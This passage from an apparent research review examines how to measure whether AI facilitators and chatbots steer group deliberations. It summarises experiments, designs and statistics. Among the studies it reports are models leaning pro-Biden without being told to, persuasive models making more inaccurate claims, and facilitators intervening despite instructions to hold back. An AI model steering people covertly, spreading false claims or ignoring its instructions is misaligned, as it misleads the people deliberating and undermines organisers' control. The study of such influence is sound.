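The last two columns show that groups often passed over the best city even when their own facts favoured it. With the LLM facilitator, the facts pointed to the best city in 63% of groups, but only 23% of groups chose it. With a human facilitator, the figures were 47% and 30%. The difference across the four arms in how often groups passed over the best city despite favourable facts was close to significant (p = 0.057). GPT-4o may have drawn out facts faster than members could use them. Its messages averaged 79 words, and some participants said they felt rushed.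 Members may also have stuck with their first impressions, since the choice was more strongly associated with facts about the city each member had favoured at the start than with facts about the best city.

A null result on accuracy does not rule out steering, and neither does a null result on agreement. There were two wrong cities, so if the AI had moved twenty groups from one to the other, the share choosing the best city would have stayed the same. When an assembly chooses between plans, there is usually no correct answer, so researchers would have to compare the full distribution of choices.

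*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* compares a chatbot with two controls, an irrelevant video and a set of written questions. Its 391 groups of three each discussed one of three American policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police. Before the discussion, each participant spent seven minutes watching the video, answering the written questions about their own view, or talking to the chatbot, which asked similar questions and was told to stay neutral. Everyone in a group did the same activity.

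| Preparation | Changed their rating during preparation | Switched between for, neutral and against | Average movement by the end (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 |
| Written questions | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 |

In a before-and-after study, the chatbot would have appeared to change the ratings of 30% of its users. But 17% of people gave a different rating after watching a video unrelated to the policy, so much of that change is normal variation between two answers to the same question. Written questions account for another 6 points, and the chatbot adds 7 more. In this experiment, the choice of baseline hardly affected the estimated gain in discussion quality, but it greatly affects the estimate of opinion change.

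By the end of the discussion, the amount of opinion change was the same in all three arms. People who had talked to the chatbot changed their minds earlier, and the others caught up while talking to their group. Two arms can move equally far in opposite directions, so the equal amounts don't rule out systematic steering by the chatbot, though the researchers take them as a sign that there was none. They also found that the direction of change did not differ between arms, which is better evidence against steering. But each of the three policies had only about 43 groups per arm, so a modest difference in direction would be easy to miss.

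The written questions were not a neutral baseline either, because people who answered them ended up with slightly more extreme views than people who watched the video (0.14 standard deviations, in an exploratory analysis). A chatbot that left people's views unchanged would therefore appear to moderate them when compared with the written exercise.

The better discussions after the chatbot came almost entirely from groups whose members started on opposite sides. In those groups, discussion quality after the chatbot was 0.38 standard deviations higher than after the video and 0.30 higher than after the written questions. The 88 groups without opposing views showed no detectable difference between the arms. Here too, an AI scored the discussions, and it was the same open model, Gemma 4, that ran the chatbot. A model may give higher scores to the style of argument that its own questions encourage.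 The researchers report that its scores agreed well with those of a Gemini model and with human ratings of 108 messages.

*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment from spring 2026 with about 400 university students. Some use AI to learn about the topic, some to integrate the group's viewpoints, some for both and some for neither. This 2×2 factorial design can show whether the two uses reinforce each other, which a simple comparison of AI with no AI cannot. The conference abstract gives no results. If the four arms are equal, each has about 100 students, so after allowing for clustering the experiment will probably detect only large effects. The students deliberate about the use of AI in higher education, and using an AI may itself change their opinion of it.

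### Replacing a human facilitator

A human-facilitator arm is meant to show what an organisation would gain or lose by switching to an AI, but the result depends on who the human facilitators are. Alsobay and colleagues recruited their 70 human facilitators on Prolific, as they did the other participants, and gave them the same core instructions as GPT-4o. They paid facilitators and other participants the same flat fee of $3.75 for roughly a quarter of an hour. According to listings the researchers collected, professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, which is at least a dozen times as much per hour.

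Groups with human facilitators raised barely more facts than groups with no facilitator. The transcripts suggest this was because the human facilitators wrote little and often didn't address members by name. They sent about nine messages each, averaging nine words, while GPT-4o sent about seven much longer messages and wrote several times as much text. GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, 23% of whom never addressed anyone by name. A professional would probably invite quiet members to speak early on. GPT-4o drew out 2.5 more facts than the human facilitators, but they were untrained strangers typing in a chat window for ten minutes, so this figure doesn't show whether it could replace a professional.

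The comparison also combines several differences. GPT-4o differed from the human facilitators in how much it wrote, how often it named people and whether members knew it was an AI. An organisation choosing between the two would get all of these differences at once, so their combined effect is the right thing to measure for that choice. A researcher who wants to know whether being an AI matters in itself would need an arm in which a person posts the AI's messages.

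Human mediators were also the baseline for the Habermas Machine, a system of LLMs named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) looks back on the 2024 experiment, in which members of a small group each wrote down their opinion and the system drafted statements meant to express what they had in common. It predicted how each member would rank the drafts, held a simulated election and returned the winner. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, who took several minutes to do what the system did in seconds.

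This baseline shows whether the AI or the human mediator writes the more popular statement. The system had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on earlier participants' ratings and rankings, and it picks the draft it predicts members will like. The comparison does not show what the groups would have concluded with no mediator, or whether a more popular statement leaned further toward one side. Groups were less divided afterwards, but writing and thinking about the question may have reduced division even without a mediator. Outperforming someone who spends a few minutes on a draft also does not show that the system would outperform a mediator who has a day to talk to everyone. Tessler and colleagues see the main opportunity in speed, fairness and scale rather than in outperforming people.

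A facilitator's incentives matter as much as their skill. A facilitator on a flat fee gains nothing from any particular outcome, but also has little reason to work hard. One who earns a bonus when the group agrees may press people to settle, and one who hopes the organisers will hire them again may lean toward the plan the organisers like. Suppose the assembly could run with three different sets of human facilitators, and the AI's result is 52 votes for plan A in each comparison.

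| Human facilitators in the comparison | Votes for A with them | AI's effect on A, with this as the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained volunteers who say little | 47 | +5 |
| Trained facilitators, as in the original example | 50 | +2 |
| Facilitators who want to please organisers who favour plan A | 54 | −2 |

The AI behaved identically in all three rows. A small gap between an AI and human facilitators might mean that neither steers the group, or that both steer it the same way. Comparing one AI with another has the same weakness. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* tested a facilitator that had developed its own rules from transcripts against AI facilitators with hand-written prompts. Groups reported less friction with the facilitator that developed its own rules, which also used 29% fewer words. But the comparison would not reveal a bias towards the same option in both kinds of facilitator.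 The researchers also ran the two versions in separate waves of participants, so the differences may partly reflect who took part.

Parisi and colleagues give another reason for leaving out human facilitators: they differ from one another, and that variation would blur the comparison. The variation is worth measuring for anyone worried about steering. If replacing one human facilitator with another regularly moves a charity's share by five points, an AI that moves it by five points is no more worrying in a single group than a change of human facilitator.

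Across many groups, the AI would still be more worrying, because human facilitators' leanings partly cancel out. Suppose each of the assembly's 11 human facilitators shifts one vote at their table, with equal chances of shifting it toward plan A or plan B. The typical net shift across the assembly is then about three votes (the square root of 11). A single AI model running all 11 tables may lean the same way at each, and if it shifts one vote toward plan A every time, plan A gains 11 votes. If an experiment recorded only the size of the shift at each table, the human facilitators and the AI would appear equally influential.

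## What can be learned by randomizing how the AI presents things?

In the last example, the AI's effect ranged from +5 to −2 depending on which human facilitators it replaced. Researchers don't have to define a "no AI" condition if they put the AI in every arm and randomize one aspect of it, such as the order in which it lists the options, the wording of a summary, the side it is instructed to favour, or the model itself. Members in every arm then know that an AI is present, so its novelty cannot explain a difference between arms.

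Suppose the assembly's AI opens the discussion by presenting both plans, and a coin flip decides which plan comes first.

| What the AI presents first | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 56 | 43 | A |
| Plan B | 48 | 51 | B |
| Average of the two | 52 | 47 | |

The order effect is 56 − 48 = 8 votes, enough to change the winner. The AI's 52 votes in the earlier tables are now an average over the two orders, which are chosen by coin flip. No single meeting would produce that narrow win for plan A, and plan B would win half of the time.

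With separate tables of nine, researchers would need about 3,100 people (31 assemblies) for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. They would need 80 assemblies for the same chance of detecting the five-vote gap between having the AI and not having it. The comparison is also close to the one the European guidelines suggest, between the real meeting and the same meeting without the technique.

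### Experiments on individuals and on groups

Few experiments have randomized an AI's output for whole groups, so most of the evidence concerns individuals. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the benefit version made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable and the harm version made them 0.27 less favourable, a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two versions. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes a little, but had no detectable effect on support for policies.

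*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) randomized whether people saw an AI summary before or after customer reviews, and varied whether each source was positive or negative. Its 278 participants judged four products sold on Amazon. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even where the summary had influenced them more. Asking an assembly's members whether the AI's opening mattered to them is therefore a poor substitute for randomizing the order.

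The change to the AI can be as small as one sentence in its instructions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people said which way they were leaning on an economic decision and then discussed it with a chatbot. Two arms used the same instructions, except that one added a line telling the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent with live groups in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job, with some facts known to only one member. An LLM facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, without knowing which candidate was best. It messaged the whole group in one arm and each member privately in another, and a third arm had no facilitator. A group counted as correct only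 if all three members chose the best candidate. In each AI arm, 26 of 46 groups were correct, against 15 of 46 without a facilitator. The host-city experiment found no such gain. Facilitated groups were much more often unanimous, so some of the gain may come from agreement and not from better judgment.

The groups with public and private delivery also differed in how many members got a prompt to speak up, with about three in five getting one in the public groups and one in four in the private groups. The system chose when to step in by reading the conversation. When an AI adapts to what people write, randomizing one feature of its output tends to change others.

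Two smaller studies varied the AI's role in a group. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 24 groups of three seniors and one junior had either no AI, an AI that posted its own counterarguments, or an AI that passed on the junior's views. Across all conditions, 80% of decisions matched what the seniors preferred. With about eight groups per condition, the study could have detected only a very large change.

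In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds, and a third of the players were agents. When the agents were instructed to stick to their own descriptions, consensus was 9.6% lower than with neutral instructions, and the agents' influence on the content of the final descriptions more than doubled by the researchers' measure. Replacing the model with a smaller one reduced that influence. However, in another condition three agents made up 12.5% of the players, which implies 24 players and probably a single group. If every condition was that small, each one supplies a single data point, and the differences could be ordinary variation between groups.

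### A bias that every version shares

Suppose that both versions of the AI's opening leave out the same objection to plan A, and that plan A would get five fewer votes if the group heard the objection, whichever plan the AI presented first.

| | Votes for A, A first | Votes for A, B first | Order effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions omit the objection | 56 | 48 | 8 | 52 |
| Both versions include it | 51 | 43 | 8 | 47 |

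The omission adds five votes to plan A whichever plan the AI presents first, so the order effect is eight votes with or without it. Any bias that adds the same amount to every arm cancels when researchers subtract one arm from another. An arm without the AI would help reveal such a bias. Plan A got 47 votes without the AI, so presenting plan A first adds nine votes and presenting plan B first still adds one.

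This has probably happened in practice. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), US registered voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, all now long out of date. Nobody told the models to persuade, but all three consistently presented pro-Biden views, and Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Comparing the three models with one another could have missed most of that shift, since they leaned the same way.

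Every group in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* had an AI facilitator instructed to stay neutral. In both of its studies, participants moved 0.15 points toward the motion under discussion, on a scale of 1 to 5. The AI, the discussion itself or the wording of the motions may have caused this shift, and the AI's effect can't be separated from the others without a group that had no AI.

A control arm also shows how much each version contributes to the difference between them. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, support for policies differed by about 0.27 standard deviations between people who read the two summaries. Compared with no summary, the harm version shifted support by 0.23 and the benefit version by a statistically insignificant 0.04, although the difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

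### The average depends on the pool of versions

The 52 depends on which versions went into the pool and how often the AI used each one, so it isn't neutral, even though each plan goes first in some versions. Suppose a third version opens with what both plans cost, and plan A gets 43 votes when the AI uses it. Adding that version to the pool would lower the 52.

| Pool of versions | Average votes for A | Effect of presenting A first, against the average |
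|---|---|---|
| A first and B first, equally often | 52 | +4 |
| A first three times as often as B first | 54 | +2 |
| A first, B first and costs first, equally often | 49 | +7 |

Opening with the costs is reasonable, and including that opening in the average turns plan A's win into a loss. The gap between A first and B first is 8 in every row, so it is the safer figure to report.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) deals with the same problem in AI agents that shop for people. The agent it tested chose whichever product came first in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials. Averaging over both orders removed this tilt from the estimate of how much a sales cue was worth to the agent. The study calls the result a summary over balanced orders and does not claim to measure the cue's strength without any order. The same limit applies to an assembly, which has to hear two plans in some order.

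### What an AI can do and what it does by default

An experiment that tells an AI to favour one side measures its *capability* to persuade. Its *default influence* is how much it sways people under ordinary instructions. Most research measures capability. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and includes only studies in which the model generated text intended to persuade. An assembly that writes its own AI's instructions mainly needs to know the default influence. Capability matters more if members worry that a supplier or an organiser has secretly instructed the AI to favour plan A.

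Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured both in one experiment. They first estimated where 43 models stood on various political issues, from the answers the models gave to survey questions. Then 1,523 Americans considered one policy proposal on each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes). For each topic, a lottery put the participant in one of six conditions:

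- In two conditions, a model that leaned conservative or liberal on the topic had instructions to argue for that side.
- In two more, the same models had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally.
- One condition used a model with instructions to present both sides.
- The control condition had no conversation.

Each conversation lasted three minutes, and then the participant supported or opposed the proposal. Participants could see whether there was a chat box but not which condition they were in.

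The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the hiring experiment, 26 groups with an AI chose the best candidate and 20 did not, so the odds were 26/20 = 1.3. Without a facilitator, the odds were 15/31 = 0.48. The odds ratio is 1.3/0.48, or about 2.7, although groups with an AI were only 1.7 times as likely to succeed (56.5% compared with 32.6%). A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the event became less likely.

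Aldahoul and colleagues counted how often people took the conservative side. The odds ratio for taking that side was 2.16 (95% confidence interval 1.74 to 2.67) with models told to argue for it and 0.65 (0.52 to 0.82) with models told to argue the liberal side, so both moved people in the intended direction. The resulting change in a person's probability of taking the conservative side depends on their starting probability.

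| Chance of taking the conservative side without persuasion | After a model argues the conservative side (2.16) | After a model argues the liberal side (0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 7% |
| 50% | 68% | 39% |
| 90% | 95% | 85% |

Averaged over participants, telling a model to argue a side moved answers 10.6 percentage points further than letting it behave naturally. That is much less than the middle row suggests, probably because party and ideology had already settled most people's answers.

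The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. Comparing people who talked to a conservative-leaning model with people who talked to a liberal-leaning one gave an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17). This comparison would miss an effect that both kinds of model shared, but people who talked to either kind were also similar to those who had a balanced conversation or none, with odds ratios of 0.97 and 0.99.

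One likely reason is that a model's survey answers differ from what it writes in ordinary conversation. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked five newer models 883 real political questions, a panel of AI judges classed between 64% and 80% of each model's responses as neutral. The judges agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

The null result seems to conflict with Potter and colleagues' earlier finding, but the two experiments used different models and measures, and one asked about candidates while the other asked about policies. Potter and colleagues had participants split 100 points between the candidates, which picks up smaller changes than a choice between support and oppose. Default influence may have fallen since 2024, but these two studies aren't enough to show that. DeliberationBench also found that chatbots without persuasive instructions shifted opinions, and it tested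 the direction of change separately for each proposal. A model that moves people left on one issue and right on another could produce an average near zero in Aldahoul and colleagues' analysis.

### Testing for equivalence

To claim that two versions of an AI have practically the same effect, researchers need an *equivalence test*, not just a null result. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and claim equivalence only if the confidence interval for the difference between versions lies entirely within the margin on both sides. They usually use a 90% interval because this amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one in each direction.

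Before collecting data, Aldahoul and colleagues set their smallest effect of interest at an odds ratio of 1.25 for each arm. Two arms that each push by 1.25 in opposite directions differ by an odds ratio of 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. The interval for the models that behaved naturally ends at 1.17, so the experiment rules out an effect that large. They also registered a futility rule, which let them stop early only if continuing was unlikely to produce a positive result, and they stopped after 1,500 people instead of 2,000. Stopping for futility cannot create a false positive, because it never ends a study on a promising result.

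Their check on the balanced conversation was less conclusive. The balanced conversation's odds ratio compared with no conversation was 1.03, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.27. The upper end of that interval is slightly above the equivalence range of 0.80 to 1.25 set by the same margin.

A margin that suits a survey may also be too wide for a vote. An odds ratio of 1.25 would take plan A from 47 votes to between 52 and 53, about the size of the AI's effect in the assembly example. Plan A won with 52 votes and would have lost if three members had switched, so the organisers might want evidence that the order of presentation moves fewer than three votes. Even if order had no effect, an experiment on separate tables would need about 24,000 people, or 245 assemblies, for an 80% chance of showing that it moves fewer than three votes.

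Identical results in a small experiment don't establish equivalence. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, public and private facilitation each had 26 of 46 groups with the outcome, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −17 to +17 percentage points. Showing that the two are within 10 points would take about 420 groups per arm.

### Registering the pool in advance

A researcher who could add or drop a version after seeing the votes could make plan A's average 54 or 49. Researchers should therefore include the pool of versions in their preregistration, which they file before collecting data. For the assembly, the preregistration would list every version, the probability of drawing each one, the main comparison and the equivalence margin. If the AI writes its messages live, the preregistration should instead specify the exact prompt, model version and settings that define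 the pool. The researchers should also save every message, since the same prompt can produce different text each time.

To measure the effect of order alone, the researchers should write the two descriptions once and swap their order. If they instead tell an AI to present plan B first, it may also write more about plan B, and the eight votes would reflect both order and content. Each side also needs several wordings, because with only one pair of summaries, a single unlucky phrase might affect the votes. Aldahoul and colleagues used several models for each side and two proposals per topic. The assembly could ask supporters of each plan to write the same number of summaries so that both sides have equal weight in the pool, though a different set of supporters would still produce a different average.

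Deadlines get in the way of randomizing how an AI presents things. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes turning residents' comments into stories for a real consultation. The researchers had to choose a style after only a brief pilot, and they chose a blend of experiences and opinions. They later ran a preregistered experiment comparing that blend with stories centred on experiences, stories centred on opinions, and lightly edited excerpts.

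Pilot results can also be misleading. Aldahoul and colleagues tested their hypotheses only on people recruited after a fixed date, whose answers had not been used to design the experiment. These people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party, the opposite of what the pilot had suggested.

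## How much comes from framing, from choice of information and from timing?

Randomizing the order in which the AI presents the two plans shows how much order matters, but not how the five votes the AI added for plan A (52 with it, 47 without) divide among framing, choice of information and timing. Organisers who want to correct the AI need to know this split, because they would fix framing by rewording its summaries, choice of information by restoring the arguments the summaries omit, and timing by posting them at a different time.

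### Following the effect through an intermediate step

Psychologists usually divide an effect with *mediation analysis*. They choose something that the treatment changes on the way to the outcome, which they call the *mediator*. The part of the effect that passes through the mediator is the *indirect effect*, and the rest is the *direct effect*. For the assembly, the mediator could be M, the number of arguments for plan A that members hear:

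Indirect effect = Y(AI, M with AI) − Y(AI, M without AI)

Direct effect = Y(AI, M without AI) − Y(no AI, M without AI)

The two add up to five votes because the shared term, Y(AI, M without AI), cancels. It is the support for plan A in an assembly that has the AI but hears only the arguments it would have heard without it. No assembly is ever in that position, which is also why path-specific objectives need a simulation.

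Researchers usually estimate the indirect effect with two regressions. One estimates how much the AI changes the mediator, and the other how votes vary with the mediator among tables in the same arm. Suppose the AI adds ten arguments for plan A across the assembly, and each extra argument is associated with 0.3 more votes. The indirect effect is 10 × 0.3 = 3 votes. If the total effect is 5 votes, the direct effect is the remaining 2.

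The 10 is reliable because a lottery decided which tables got the AI. The 0.3 is much less reliable, since the number of arguments each table heard wasn't random. Members who already lean toward plan A will make more arguments for it and vote for it more often, even if the arguments persuade nobody. If that accounts for half of the 0.3, information contributed 1.5 votes instead of 3.

Mediation analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Surveying members beforehand helps, but researchers cannot tell from the data whether they measured everything that matters. The AI may also change a factor that affects both. If it makes the meeting friendlier, members may speak up more and also give way to the majority more, and the usual adjustment for friendliness doesn't correctly divide the AI's effect among its pathways.

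According to *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, statisticians have made this criticism for decades and researchers have largely ignored it. The paper recommends *implicit mediation analysis*, in which the experimenter adds or removes parts of the treatment and compares the outcomes. For an AI facilitator, those parts can be framing, choice of information and timing.

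### Switching each channel on and off

In a *factorial* experiment, a separate lottery sets each channel to on or off, so three channels give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells. "On" is whatever the AI normally does. "Off" needs a definition for each channel:

- With framing off, the AI uses plain wording that supporters of both plans have approved.
- With information off, it reports every argument that anyone has made, in equal detail.
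- With timing off, it posts on a fixed schedule.

Suppose the AI with all three channels off leaves plan A at 47 votes, the same as having no AI.

| Channels on | Votes for A | Gain over 47 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 0 | B |
| Framing | 48 | 1 | B |
| Information | 49 | 2 | B |
| Timing | 47 | 0 | B |
| Framing and information | 51 | 4 | A |
| Framing and timing | 48 | 1 | B |
| Information and timing | 50 | 3 | A |
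| All three | 52 | 5 | A |

This design is safer than mediation analysis because it assigns every channel at random. A group that already leans toward plan A is no more likely than any other to get summaries that leave out the case for plan B. But the design only shows how each part of the AI's behaviour affects the vote, not what happens inside the group to produce the change.

Framing, information and timing gain 1, 2 and 0 votes when each is switched on alone, which adds up to 3 instead of 5. The other 2 votes come from *interactions*, where two channels together have more (or less) effect than the sum of their separate effects. Framing and information together gain 4 votes, one more than their separate gains, perhaps because a warm description of plan A works better when nobody has heard the objections. Information and timing also gain one extra vote together, perhaps because a selective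 summary has more effect just before the ballot. Framing and timing gain nothing extra.

Starting with the full AI and switching off one channel at a time gives different numbers. Plan A loses 2 votes without framing, 4 without information and 1 without timing. The total of 7 includes each interaction between two channels twice, because the interaction disappears when either channel is off. Of the three changes, only switching off information would make plan A lose the decision.

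### Sharing out the five votes

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, gives shares that do add up to 5. Each channel's share is the number of votes gained when it is switched on, averaged over every possible order of switching the channels on one at a time.

| Order of switching on | Framing | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, information, timing | 1 | 3 | 1 |
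| Framing, timing, information | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Information, framing, timing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Information, timing, framing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Timing, framing, information | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Timing, information, framing | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

In this example, each channel gets the gain it produces alone plus half of every interaction it takes part in. Information gets 2 + ½ + ½ = 3, and timing gets 0 + ½ = ½. This is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, such as sharing out the whole total and giving nothing to a channel that never changes the result.

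But no one would observe timing's half vote, because timing adds no votes when information is off and one vote when it is on. An organiser who reads "information: 3.0" and restores the missing arguments will see plan A lose 4 votes, not 3. If a different AI's channels added 1.5, 3.0 and 0.5 votes with no interactions, the Shapley values would be the same, but plan A would lose only 3 votes. Splitting an interaction equally is also a convention. When one vote moves only if the wording is warm and the objections are missing, the data provide no basis for crediting half of it to framing and half to information.

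The shares also depend on how "off" is defined. If the plain AI reported only the most common arguments instead of all of them, the gains from information would probably shrink, and the other shares could change too. For these reasons, researchers should publish all eight cells next to any Shapley values.

When all the cells are measured, every table helps to estimate every channel, so testing three channels takes no more tables than testing one with an effect of the same size. Even so, with separate tables of nine and the same assumptions as before, detecting the three-vote effect of information would take about 22,000 people, and detecting a one-vote interaction would take about 800,000. Real experiments will need more sensitive outcomes than votes, such as ratings from before and after the discussion.

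### What the evidence says about information

The largest body of evidence comes from one-on-one conversations with a chatbot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The models were instructed to persuade, so the results measure how persuasive they can be, not how much they influence people by default. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation.

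Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Most other strategies helped less, and moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assigned the strategies at random, so it's safe to conclude that asking for facts made the models more persuasive. Their explanation, that the models were more persuasive because they gave more facts, is a mediation claim. They counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. However, they didn't randomize the number of claims, and an instruction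 to supply facts may also change the length and tone of a message.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.1 claims per conversation and moved opinions by 15.9 points, while the average condition made 5.6 claims and moved them by 9.4. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims could account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points. The true share is smaller if models that make more claims also persuade for other reasons.

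More claims also meant more false ones. In the *Levers* study, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling one model to make facts up led to more inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. So if a factorial experiment finds that information changed three votes, the members may have learned something true, learned something false or only heard a longer list of claims.

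In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to switching a factor on and off. They held some AI persuaders to the message length and speed of elite debaters, about 55 words after a 92-second wait instead of 294 words almost at once. The AI's claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had coached themselves against the AI disappeared.

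Because this change was randomized, it is stronger evidence than a count of claims. But the limit changed more than the information. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, but their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood also fell, by 6 to 7 points. The limit also changed the timing, because it altered the speed of the replies.

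There is much less evidence from groups. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AIs in discussions of Dutch climate policy. The *supportive* AI summarised the discussion, looked for common ground and suggested compromises. The *deliberative* AI identified which viewpoint was missing, using profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 people, and presented evidence-based arguments from that viewpoint. Both posted at fixed moments, which held timing constant.

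Most groups ended with more moderate views after the deliberative AI, while two of the four moved further in the direction they already leaned after the supportive AI. Xia and colleagues conclude that the deliberative AI worked mainly by balancing the pool of arguments and less by easing the pressure to agree with others. They base this on participants' ratings, which differed more for the AI's effect on the arguments (5.17 for the deliberative AI, 3.98 for the supportive AI) than for its effect on social pressure (4.50 and 3.86).

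The idea is sensible, but the study can't establish it. It had 16 students in four groups, no arm without an AI and no significance tests, and Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive. The mechanism analysis compares two average ratings and never links them to changes in anyone's opinion. It also relies on participants knowing what influenced them, and shoppers in the experiment on AI review summaries were poor judges of what had influenced them. The deliberative AI presented its arguments through an invented person, so it changed the framing too.

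Two larger group experiments suggest that sharing more information in a discussion doesn't guarantee a different decision. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that their LLM facilitator mainly influenced which facts came up, not how groups used them. In the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues counted the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew at the start. Groups revealed 2.3 of these facts with a public facilitator, 1.9 with private facilitators and 1.7 with none, and only the public facilitator's gain was significant. Yet private facilitation improved decisions just as much, and both kinds increased messages of agreement by nearly 60%.

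### What the evidence says about framing

In classic experiments, researchers describe the same consequences to some people as gains and to others as losses. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts that people tend to prefer a sure outcome when they read about gains and are more willing to take a risk when they read about losses. The facts are the same, so the wording must account for the difference.

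Comparable tests of an AI's wording are hard to find, and there may be none for live groups. Xu and colleagues showed people searching online summaries that stressed either benefits or harms. The two versions probably differed in both facts and wording, so the half a standard deviation between them probably reflects both. The poor result for moral reframing in the *Levers* study doesn't isolate the effect of wording either, because models told to use moral reframing also used fewer facts than models told to supply them.

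Using an AI in place of human participants to fill the gap would be inexpensive but risky. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* gave an AI decision model a gain-or-loss problem in an edited scenario. The model chose the certain option all 1,000 times, whether it read about gains or losses. It assigned the risky option a probability about 11 points lower for losses than for gains, whereas people usually become more willing to take the risk when facing losses.

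An assembly could run the missing test by writing two summaries from one list of facts. Readers who haven't seen the list would write down everything they learn from each summary. If their notes on the two summaries differ, the summaries contain different information. Even if the notes match, the test may not isolate framing completely, because members may get information from the wording itself. Those who read that a plan "keeps 30 of the town's 40 bus routes" may take the positive wording as a hint that the facilitator, or whoever set it up, favours the plan.

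### What the evidence says about timing

Few experiments randomize when an AI enters a group's work, and *Too Late to Prune* is the clearest of them. It gave 148 teams of three a product-design task with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop them, and 10 to review. Some teams had an AI assistant only during the search, and others had the same assistant only during selection. Both sets of teams used it about equally often, averaging 14.9 and 13.8 queries respectively.

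Expert raters scored the early-access teams 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher for creativity than the late-access teams (p = 0.018). Late access gave no detectable gain over having no AI. The explanation is that teams compared the early ideas before choosing which to submit. Early access raised the pool from about 4 ideas to about 20, which teams cut to fewer than three proposals. Teams often submitted ideas that arrived after the cut without comparing them with others, sometimes without the other members having seen them. In an assembly, the effect of timing may depend on whether the AI raises an option before or after members narrow the list, rather than on the clock time.

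The experiment also shows that timing can change the information a team gets. During selection, 29% of queries from teams that had just received the assistant were about new options, compared with 11% from teams that had used it from the start, although the assistant and its instructions were the same. But the experiment measured creativity rather than a vote, and teams chose when to consult the assistant. An AI chair that speaks unprompted may behave differently. With about 30 teams per schedule, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

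*When Should AI Chime In?* held each message fixed and compared where language models placed it in a group chat with where the participants wanted it. When 15 models decided live, 46.4% of their placements came before any participant thought the message acceptable, and only 1.0% came too late. The models' explanations almost always mentioned the message's relevance and almost never mentioned waiting. This suggests that, by default, AIs speak earlier than people want.

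Telling the AI to hold back may not work. In the simulated discussions of *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), LLM facilitators intervened at nearly every opportunity despite instructions to act only when necessary. An experimenter who wants to remove the AI's control over timing should therefore enforce the schedule in software, not in the prompt. There seem to be no experiments that randomise when an AI summarises a live debate or calls the vote, although timing is one of the more obvious ways a chair can affect a result.

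### When one message does everything

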